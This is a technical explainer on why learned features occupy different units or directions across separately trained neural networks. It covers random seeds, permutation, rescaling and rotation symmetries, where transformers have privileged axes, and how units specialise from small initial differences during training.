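# Why learned features land in different positions across neural networks

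## What it means for a feature to have a position

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Because training starts from random numbers, two networks with the same design and training data finish with different numbers, though they tend to perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, and the copies' accuracies on held-out images ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Such networks also tend to detect many of the same things in their input, but they usually hold each detector in a different place.

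### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, which much of the literature calls a neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, its activation is

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, $b$ the bias, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Units sit in layers, and each layer reads the activations of the one before it. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, one small set of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a map of activations called a channel. A whole channel counts as one unit.

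Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of training examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights and biases, $\eta$ the step size and $L_B$ the loss on the batch. The procedure repeats this step many thousands of times. The rule does not specify what any unit should detect, so this depends on the unit's starting weights and the many small updates that follow.

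The function of some units is easy to recognise. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of curve detectors in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each unit in the family responds to curved lines and boundaries in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one of these units, the unit's activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. The weights are consistent with this account, since each detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, with positive weights arranged along the arc it responds to.

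Language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), have comparably clear units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 and found a unit that is active almost exclusively when the previous token contains a comma. GPT-2 is a transformer, a design in which each layer has two blocks. An attention block, made of several attention heads, moves information between tokens, and a block of ordinary units (the MLP) then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

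### One unit, or a direction across many

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a given angle or a preceding comma. A single unit may represent a feature, as in both examples above, but several units can also represent it together. If a layer has $n$ units, their activations on a given input form a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A feature can lie along an axis or along any other direction. For instance, in a layer with two units whose activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ might track the presence of a wheel even though neither activation does so alone.

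The axes deserve special attention only in some parts of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, as a case where they do not. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights applied to it by the inverse, changes what every axis means but not how the model behaves. A nonlinear function applied to each unit separately removes this freedom to change the axes, because it treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. Such axes are called privileged, and features often, but not always, line up with them.

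One reason for the exceptions is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has units by giving them almost perpendicular directions, and the interference does little harm when few features are active at once. Units then respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a unit dedicated to detecting cars, whose output the next layer spreads over units that mostly detect dogs. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can also respond to several things without superposition, when features are exactly perpendicular but don't line up with the units.

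Researchers still disagree about how much of a language model's computation takes place along unit axes. Many have thought that single units respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable, and have instead used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched for the smallest set of components that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP units were enough, which is similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features required. They needed roughly a hundred times as many components when they used the MLP's output, where the axes are not privileged. The paper studies only one grammatical task in detail, so it shows that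 units can be a good basis for description, but not how often they are.

A feature's position is the layer it is in and the unit or direction that represents it there. A unit's number in its layer is only a label. Li and colleagues note that reordering a layer's units along with their weights gives an equivalent network.

### What can differ between two runs

Two training runs with the same design and data can differ because several parts of training are random. The initial weights are random. Training programs shuffle the examples, and many reshuffle them on every pass through the data. Image training usually adds augmentation, which alters the images at random with changes such as crops and mirror flips. Some methods also add randomness to the network itself, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step.

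A number called the seed fixes such random choices, and each source of randomness can have its own seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), changing the ordering seed while keeping the augmentation seed fixed gives the network the same altered images in a different order. When the seeds for initial weights, order and augmentation were all fixed, repeated runs in that setup produced the same network every time. Many model collections are less finely controlled. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, uses one seed for both the initial weights and the data order, so a difference between two of those models cannot be traced to either source alone.

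Hardware adds a source of variation that no seed controls. Graphics processors often add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a discrepancy of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Users can switch the effect off, which reduces speed by about 15%. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on ordinary processors could agree completely, but runs on accelerator chips still disagreed somewhat after the experimenters had fixed everything else. These discrepancies matter despite their size, because even extremely small disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect*.

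Researchers can also deliberately change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the architecture or the training data. Gurnee and colleagues treat a new seed as the smallest possible change, and use the similarity between networks trained from different seeds as a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

### Moved, divided or missing

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, learn to recognise road signs from the same photographs and differ only in their random seeds. In A, unit 12 of the second layer responds to red rims. In B, unit 12 of that layer does something unrelated, but unit 40 responds to red rims on the same photographs as A's unit 12, so the feature has a different position in each network. Its position would also differ if B's rim detector were in the third layer, or if B represented the feature along a direction spread over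 several units.

Colour in the middle of the sign might go differently. Suppose A has one unit that measures the amount of red, $r$, and another that measures the amount of blue, $b$. B has one unit for $r+b$ and one for $r-b$ (ignoring, for simplicity, that a ReLU would cut off negative values). Either pair can be computed from the other, since

$$r = \tfrac12\big[(r+b)+(r-b)\big].$$

No single unit of B measures red, though. If red and blue vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between A's red unit and either unit of B is only about 0.71 in absolute value. Both networks represent the same two-dimensional subspace but divide it differently among their units. The number of units can also differ. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover a subspace of human faces with six units and another with five, so any one-to-one pairing would leave one unit unmatched.

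Finally, suppose a photographer's watermark appears on some of the stop-sign pictures, and A has a unit for it. B recognises stop signs by their shape, and no unit or combination of units in B tracks the watermark. This feature is missing from B, even though both networks label the signs correctly.

A search for matching units would find the red rim, return a middling score for red and blue, and fail on the watermark. Scores from real networks are harder to interpret, because a poor match can mean either that the networks divide the same information differently among their units or that one of them lacks the feature. Li and colleagues found some units with nearly perfect counterparts in another network and some with none, but wrote that the unmatched features were not represented in the other network "at least not by a single neuron". To show that a feature is missing altogether, one has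 to rule out every direction in every layer. The test also has to be fairly simple, because B's input pixels contain the watermark, and a powerful enough decoder could recover it from early activations whether or not B uses it.

### Which features, and where

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which states that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They presented the hypothesis as speculation and called their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that four image classifiers with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network) all had curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture. They also warned that correlation could mislead, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together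 without being the same feature.

The evidence is broader now. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview, cites similar representations across networks with different random starts, widths, architectures and even training objectives, and the similarity grows as models get larger and better. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores how widely 162 trained vision models share each dimension of their representations. The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a baseline that involved no learning, but the models share some dimensions far more than others. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that a few hundred features common to a pair of vision models retain 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both.

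Two networks can learn the same features but have them in different positions. Shuffling the units in one layer of a trained network, along with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, produces a network that computes the same function from the same features. Universality holds perfectly between the original and the copy, even though almost every feature in that layer has a new position.

Separately trained models can also represent similar content in different places. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 grammatical constructs of Python and 57 of Rust. For each construct, Wilam identified the units that were active whenever it appeared, then measured the share that stayed inactive when the keyword appeared outside its grammatical role, such as in a comment. The two models ranked the constructs similarly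 on this share, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The models differ in training data, architecture and random initialization, so the comparison cannot identify the cause of the shift. Features can also differ in direction within a layer. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that small transformers trained from different seeds, the largest with 70 million parameters, hold matching features in residual-stream coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation.

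The question "Do two networks learn the same thing?" is therefore too loose, and Gurnee and colleagues split it into four levels. Functional universality concerns only behaviour, such as whether two language models make the same next-token predictions. Algorithmic universality concerns the steps, such as whether every transformer that learns to sort strings uses the same procedure. Researchers have disagreed about whether algorithmic universality holds for addition modulo a fixed number. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks learn entirely different circuits for it, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the seemingly different circuits have equivalent geometry, so a common solution is again possible.

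Representational universality concerns whether networks hold the same information, for example whether every language model tracks each token's position in the text. Implementation universality is the most demanding kind because it requires individual components to do the same specialised job in different models. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of units met their standard for this across seeds. The same concern applies to attention heads, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) cautions against treating a circuit from one trained model as the definitive account of a task until it has been found across several seeds.

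All four are matters of degree, but they clearly distinguish the road-sign examples. The red rim detector is universal in its implementation, even though it has moved. Red and blue are universal as representations but not as implementations. The watermark feature is not universal as a representation, although the networks still behave the same on ordinary signs.

Even when implementation universality holds, a feature's position is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues compared each unit with every unit in every layer of the other models, so their definition of a universal unit allowed matches at any depth. The closest matches still tended to lie at similar depths.

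## Rearrangements that leave a network's behaviour unchanged

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Shuffling a layer's units together with their weights is one example. Symmetries account for much of the variation in where features land, because equivalent arrangements have the same loss, so minimising the loss doesn't determine which one a network learns. Some symmetries only renumber the units, but others can rotate a layer's axes in any direction, so it makes little sense to ask which axis holds a feature in such a layer.

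### Reordering the units of a layer

Take a network with $L$ layers, let $x_0$ be the input, and let each layer compute

$$x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Row $j$ of $W_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{i+1}$ holds the weights that the next layer applies to that unit. A permutation matrix $P_i$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by it reorders the entries. Its transpose puts them back: $P_i^\top P_i = I$. Now pick any permutation for each hidden layer and replace the weights and biases with

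$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^\top, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i.$$

The left matrix moves each unit's incoming weights to the unit's new position, and the right matrix reorders the columns to match the new order of the layer below. The input and final output keep their order ($P_0 = P_L = I$) because each pixel and label has a fixed meaning.

To see that nothing else changes, suppose the layer below already produces its old activations in the new order, $x_{i-1}' = P_{i-1}x_{i-1}$. Then

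$$x_i' = \sigma(P_i W_i P_{i-1}^\top P_{i-1} x_{i-1} + P_i b_i) = \sigma\big(P_i (W_i x_{i-1} + b_i)\big) = P_i\,\sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + b_i) = P_i x_i.$$

The supposition holds for the input, so it holds for layer 1, then layer 2, and so on up to the output, where $P_L = I$ and the two networks agree exactly. The same argument works for convolutional layers if the permutation moves whole channels with their filters. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, a 2023 paper on the consequences of such symmetries, notes that this convolutional case has received little study.

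Only the third equality depends on $\sigma$. It holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each unit's sum separately, so reordering before or after applying it gives the same result. If half the units in a layer used ReLU and the other half used a different function, the argument would only hold for swaps within each half.

A layer of 512 units has $512!$ orderings, or about $3.5\times10^{1166}$. Every hidden layer has its own ordering, so the counts multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate about $10^{35160}$ equivalent arrangements for the image classifier VGG16 and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

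### Two units, swapped and averaged

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2.$$

The first unit measures how far $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and the second measures the reverse. At $x = (1,0)$ the activations are $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = 2$. Swapping the units along with their weights gives

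$$h_1' = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2' = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y' = 3h_1' + 2h_2'.$$

At $(1,0)$ the activations are now $h_1' = 0$ and $h_2' = 1$, and the output is still 2. The two networks also give the same output at every other input.

Averaging their weights, however, destroys the function. The first-layer weights are

$$\tfrac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

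and the output weights are both 2.5. Neither hidden unit ever becomes active, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Along the straight line from one set of weights to the other, the output at $(1,0)$ falls from 2 to 1.125 a quarter of the way along and to 0 at the midpoint, then rises to 1.125 at three quarters and back to 2 at the far end. If 2 is the correct answer, both networks have zero loss on this input and every network between them has a positive loss. This rise in loss is called a loss barrier. The two networks have identical features, so the barrier here comes entirely from the features' positions. Swapping the units back before averaging would remove it, and algorithms for aligning larger networks search for the reordering that does the same.

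### Training a reordered network

The symmetry also holds throughout training. Suppose the small network trains on the input $(1,0)$ with target 1, half the squared error as its loss, and a step size of 0.1. The output is too high by 1. Gradient descent changes the first unit's incoming weights from $(1,-1)$ to $(0.8,-1)$ and its output weight from 2 to 1.9. The second unit is inactive, so its weights don't change. In the swapped copy, the unit with incoming weights $(1,-1)$ is the second one, and it receives the same updates, so the two networks are still swapped copies of each other after the step.

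In general, write $\theta$ for all the weights and biases as one long list and $T\theta$ for the reordered list, where $T$ is a large permutation matrix. The loss on any batch satisfies $L_B(T\theta) = L_B(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $T^\top\nabla L_B(T\theta) = \nabla L_B(\theta)$, and since $T^\top T = I$,

$$\nabla L_B(T\theta) = T\,\nabla L_B(\theta).$$

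One step of gradient descent from the reordered weights therefore gives

$$T\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_B(T\theta) = T\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta)\big),$$

which is the reordered version of the original step. Repeating the argument covers the whole run, provided both networks see the same batches. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove the result this way, by induction over steps. It extends to momentum, which averages recent gradients, and to Adam, which scales each weight's step using that weight's own past gradients. They expect it to fail for optimisers that are themselves trained networks, such as VeLO. Adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights, a common way to keep weights small, makes no difference, because reordering the terms of a sum leaves its value unchanged.

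The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On real hardware, reordering a layer's units changes the order in which the next layer adds its inputs. The resulting small rounding differences can make the reordered copy gradually diverge from the original, for reasons unrelated to its features.

The probability that training ends at weights $\theta$ is the probability of drawing a starting point that leads there. Reordering all of those starting points gives exactly the ones that lead to the reordered $\theta$. Training programs usually draw the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, so a starting point and its reordered version are equally probable, and therefore so are the two end points. Laurent and colleagues prove this for every permutation of every hidden layer. The result also holds when the data order is random, because the argument applies to each order separately.

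They also show the effect in a toy experiment. They plotted the distribution of the output weights across 10,000 checkpoints of networks with two hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points. The main cluster appeared twice, as mirror images, because each solution occurred with its hidden units in either order.

A feature that always ends up in exactly one of a layer's 512 units therefore has a 1 in 512 chance of landing in any given unit. Across independently seeded runs, unit 12 of one network has no more in common with unit 12 of another than with unit 40. A unit's index matters only within a particular run, once the program has drawn the initial weights and made the units different. The symmetry does not determine whether two runs find the same features, and Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) confirm in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*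 that separately trained networks are not exact reorderings of each other.

### Which directions a nonlinearity singles out

Permutations are far from the only way to rearrange a layer's activations. A rotation would spread each feature over many units, and the next layer could in principle undo it. Whether this works depends on the nonlinearity. Godfrey and colleagues ask, for a given $\sigma$, which invertible matrices $A$ have a partner $B$ such that

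$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

If $B$ exists, the next layer's weights can absorb its inverse and the network's output does not change.

For ReLU, a rotation by 45 degrees has no matching $B$. If $z = (0,-1)$, then $\mathrm{relu}(z) = (0,0)$, so $B\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is zero for every $B$. But the rotation turns $z$ into about $(0.71,-0.71)$, and ReLU turns that into $(0.71, 0)$. The rotated layer's output is nonzero where the original's is zero, and no choice of later weights can correct for the difference.

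The matrices that can be moved from before a ReLU to after it are permutations combined with positive rescaling of individual units. For the sigmoid function, only permutations can be moved this way, and if the layer has no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) adds two comparisons. With tanh, flipping a unit's sign is also a symmetry, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. With a radial nonlinearity, which stretches or shrinks the whole activation vector by an amount that depends only on its length, every rotation is a symmetry. A nonlinearity therefore creates privileged axes only if it acts on each unit separately.

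Godfrey and colleagues show that a ReLU layer's symmetries are exactly the invertible linear maps that send the set of positive unit axes to itself. Conversely, if all these symmetries preserve a finite set of rays, each ray lies along a unit axis, in the positive or negative direction. The symmetries alone therefore determine the unit axes.

Researchers compared random rotations with random permutations with rescaling in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The rotations reduced accuracy significantly more, as expected from the algebra.

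That experiment concerns what later layers can undo, and leaves open whether features align with the privileged axes. Godfrey and colleagues tested this more directly by counting the directions in a layer that matched concepts people can name, first along the unit axes and then after rotating them. Earlier work had found single units easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. In a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, neither of which applies a nonlinearity to the output of its residual blocks, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable directions. So the advantage of single units seems to depend on an elementwise nonlinearity at that point in the network. The test counts only features that match its list of concepts, so it may miss others.

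### Changing a unit's scale

Rescaling leaves a feature in its unit but changes how strongly the unit responds. Since $\mathrm{relu}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any $c>0$, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. In the small network, the first unit could have incoming weights $(2,-2)$ and output weight 1, and $y$ would still be 2 at $(1,0)$. The axis and its positive direction are fixed, but the scale is arbitrary. The raw size of an activation therefore means little when comparing two ReLU networks, but correlations between activations are unaffected.

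A related change splits a feature between units. Because $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \mathrm{relu}(0.3z) + \mathrm{relu}(0.7z)$, a network with a spare unit could replace $h_1$ with two units that have 0.3 and 0.7 times its incoming weights, each with output weight 2. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) includes such splits among the symmetries of ReLU layers. Dividing the outgoing weight instead of the incoming weights works for any nonlinearity. Both new units are perfectly correlated with the old one, but a one-to-one pairing would leave one of them unmatched.

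Training keeps reordered networks equivalent, but not rescaled ones. Multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$, so an enlarged weight takes a smaller step when it needs a larger one to keep the networks equivalent. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard optimiser corrects for this. Suppose a model outputs the product $ab$ and has loss $(ab)^2/2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both give 1. With step size 0.01, Adam's first step lowers every weight by 0.01 regardless of its scale. The models then give different outputs, $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.980$ and $9.99 \times 0.09 = 0.899$.

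The effect can be large. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained transformer with 123.8 million parameters and then resumed training. The loss was almost unchanged at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 points higher than in the control run. A penalty on squared weights also favours some scales over others, but Laurent and colleagues found that small networks trained with this penalty never reached the scaling that would minimise it. Unlike different orderings, different scales are therefore not equally likely.

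A permutation $T$ of the weights satisfies $T^\top T = I$, so the gradient transforms in the same way as the weights. Rotations also satisfy this condition, but rescaling does not.

Some ReLU networks have symmetries other than permutation and rescaling. For example, a unit whose incoming weights are all zero outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or $-1$, but neither permutation nor rescaling turns one version into the other. Zhao and colleagues report evidence that such hidden symmetries are less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones. Under known conditions, any two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutation and sign flips.

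### Where transformers have fixed axes

A transformer combines parts with very different symmetries, so a feature's position is much better defined in some of them than in others.

| Part of the transformer | Changes that preserve the output | Fixed | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP units with GELU | Reordering | Unit axes, with their sign and scale | Order of the units |
| MLP units with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Unit axes and their sign | Order and scale |
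| MLP units with SwiGLU | Reordering, and rescaling of the ungated path | Unit axes | Order, scale and sign |
| Attention heads | Reordering | Division into heads | Order of the heads |
| Queries and keys in one head | Any invertible map | Their combined product | All axes |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within each plane | The planes and their order | Axes within each plane |
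| Values in one head | Any invertible map | Product of value and output matrices | All axes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection for the whole network | Lengths and angles | All axes |

The MLP units behave like those of an ordinary hidden layer. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows reordering but not rescaling. Many recent models instead use SwiGLU, in which each unit multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear sum of the inputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can rescale each unit's linear sum and compensate in its outgoing weights. Because this sum is linear, the scaling factor can also be negative, so a SwiGLU unit that goes strongly positive for a feature in one network may go strongly negative for it in another.

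*GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to compress language models, finds that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden activations. The outgoing matrix can undo the rotation, but no linear step directly before that matrix can produce it. The MLP's unit axes are privileged for the same reason as those of a simple ReLU layer.

#### Inside and between attention heads

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order has no effect on the total. Which head does a given job is as arbitrary as which MLP unit holds a given feature. The division into heads is not arbitrary, however, because each head computes its own attention pattern using a separate softmax, which is nonlinear.

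Within a head, the weights form a query $q = W_Q x$ for the token that receives information and a key $k = W_K x$ for each token that might supply it. The attention score is their dot product, $q^\top k$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$. The new score is

$$(Mq)^\top (M^{-1})^\top k = q^\top M^\top (M^{-1})^\top k = q^\top k.$$

No coordinate of the query or key has a meaning of its own, because one can mix the coordinates freely without changing any score. The same is true of the values. Attention takes a weighted sum of the vectors $W_V x$ and multiplies it by $W_O$, so replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $N$. Theus and colleagues therefore describe a head by two products that none of these changes affect, $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ in the notation used here.

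Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that rotary position encoding, now common in language models, removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. The encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The dot product of a query and a key then includes a rotation that depends on the distance between their tokens. The matrix $M$ cancels only if it commutes with that rotation for every distance.

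The query and key maps that leave a rotary attention head's behaviour unchanged rotate and scale the plane of each coordinate pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of $128^2 = 16{,}384$. The encoding rotates each plane at a different speed, so the planes cannot be swapped. A plane's index therefore has the same meaning in two networks with the same encoding, unlike an MLP unit's index, although the axes within each plane are still arbitrary. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, the only symmetries of a rotary attention layer are these maps, head reordering, and the free choice of $N$, the invertible map applied to the values.

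Some models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) works out that the map applied to each query head in a group must then match the one applied to their shared key. The heads' axes are still arbitrary, but they are no longer independent of one another.

#### The residual stream

The residual stream passes through a normalisation step before each block reads it. In its basic form, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant:

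$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

A rotation $R$ doesn't change a vector's length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. Rotating the whole stream therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, provided every matrix that reads from the stream changes from $W$ to $WR^\top$ and every matrix that writes to it changes from $W$ to $RW$. The word embeddings rotate with the stream, and the final output matrix changes like the other matrices that read from it. All of these matrices must use the same $R$, because each block adds its output to what is already in the stream. Residual image networks have a similar constraint. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by residual connections must share one transformation, so a unit cannot change position in only one of them.

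*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, tested this in a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. A shared rotation left the next-token probabilities essentially unchanged, while giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them considerably. In real models, RMSNorm usually multiplies each axis by a learned gain, so a shared rotation would change the output unless the gains are first merged into the matrices that follow. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average over all axes, but Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite it as RMSNorm with adjusted weights on either side. Even without that adjustment, replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm in the *ARO* test made very little difference.

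Up to these adjustments, the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged axes. Coordinate 7 in one model has no special relation to coordinate 7 in another, and a feature's direction is meaningful only relative to other directions in the same model. The training argument also applies to rotations, since they satisfy $T^\top T = I$. If the initial weights follow a Gaussian distribution and the model has no gains, plain gradient descent makes every rotation of the stream equally likely. McCann's finding that small transformers' streams differ by an essentially random rotation is consistent with this. Adam, however, adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate, so the argument holds for permutations but not for rotations, and training with Adam can favour particular axes even though the architecture does not.

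## How random initial weights decide which unit learns which feature

Across many random seeds, each unit in a layer is equally likely to learn a given feature, but within a single run the units start with different random weights. Training amplifies these differences until the units respond to different features. If all the units started with the same weights, gradient descent would update them identically, and they could learn different features only if something else, such as rounding errors, separated them.

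### Identical units stay identical

Suppose two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Let $T$ be the matrix that swaps them, so $T\theta = \theta$. Reordering a network's weights reorders its gradient in the same way, and therefore

$$\nabla L_B(\theta) = T\,\nabla L_B(\theta).$$

If two units in the same layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, swapping them doesn't change the gradient, so both receive the same update and stay identical. This holds for every batch, so the random choice of training examples cannot separate them. With exact arithmetic, a layer of 512 identical units would stay identical throughout training and could compute no more than a layer with one unit.

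Even units that start out slightly different can become identical during training. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* describes two causes. A strong penalty on squared weights favours identical units, because replacing two different weight vectors with their average reduces the sum of squares. Noisy gradients can have the same effect when the step size is large. When the units are nearly identical, each step multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends on the batch. If that factor is 1.6 for half the batches and 0.5 for the rest, its average is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the difference by $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so the difference shrinks towards zero in a typical run.

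Two units that start with the same incoming weights can still become different if their outgoing weights differ, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, trained small networks on handwritten digits after giving groups of hidden units the same incoming weights. Networks that started with fewer distinct units were less accurate, and some results suggested that the copies were worse than having no extra units. Adding a little random noise to each copy largely removed the problem.

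Units in a layer can learn different features even when they start out identical. ConstNet, a convolutional network in which all the features in a layer are the same at initialization, still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. The small rounding differences that graphics processors introduce were enough to separate the units. The initial weights of such a network contain no information about which unit will learn which feature.

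### A plateau, then specialisation

It is easier to follow how units separate when the features to be learned are known in advance. In a teacher-student experiment, researchers fix one network, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Each hidden unit of the teacher counts as a known feature. In 1995, Saad and Solla derived exact equations for the student's training in networks with one hidden layer and a very large number of inputs (*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*).

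Their student computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(\mathbf{J}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\xi}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is the input, $\mathbf{J}_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, and $g$ is an S-shaped function. The teacher has the same form, with weights $\mathbf{B}_n$. Every output weight is fixed at 1, so training changes only the incoming weights. The overlap $R_{in} = \mathbf{J}_i\cdot\mathbf{B}_n$ measures how closely student unit $i$ matches teacher unit $n$. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so student unit $i$ has fully learned feature $n$ when $R_{in}=1$ and its other overlaps are zero.

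Saad and Solla followed a student with three units learning from a teacher with three. The initial overlaps were random and no larger than $10^{-12}$. At first all nine overlaps rose together towards

$$R^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.26.$$

At this point every student unit has learned nearly the same blend of all three features. The loss plateaus, at about 0.02 when the learning rate is small.

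This blended solution is unstable. If one student unit has a slightly larger overlap with the first teacher unit than with the others, gradient descent increases that overlap and reduces the other two. Near the plateau, a rise of $r$ in the leading overlap goes with a fall of $r/(K-1)$ in each of the rest, and $r$ grows exponentially with time constant

$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

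For three units, the time constant $\tau$ is about 22, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of examples per input. Even very small differences matter because they grow exponentially. A difference of $10^{-12}$ takes fewer than 30 time constants to reach order 1, and one a thousand times smaller takes only about seven more.

Once the differences are large, the loss falls towards zero and each student unit matches a different teacher unit. Three units allow six equally good assignments, and the initial overlaps determine which one a run reaches.

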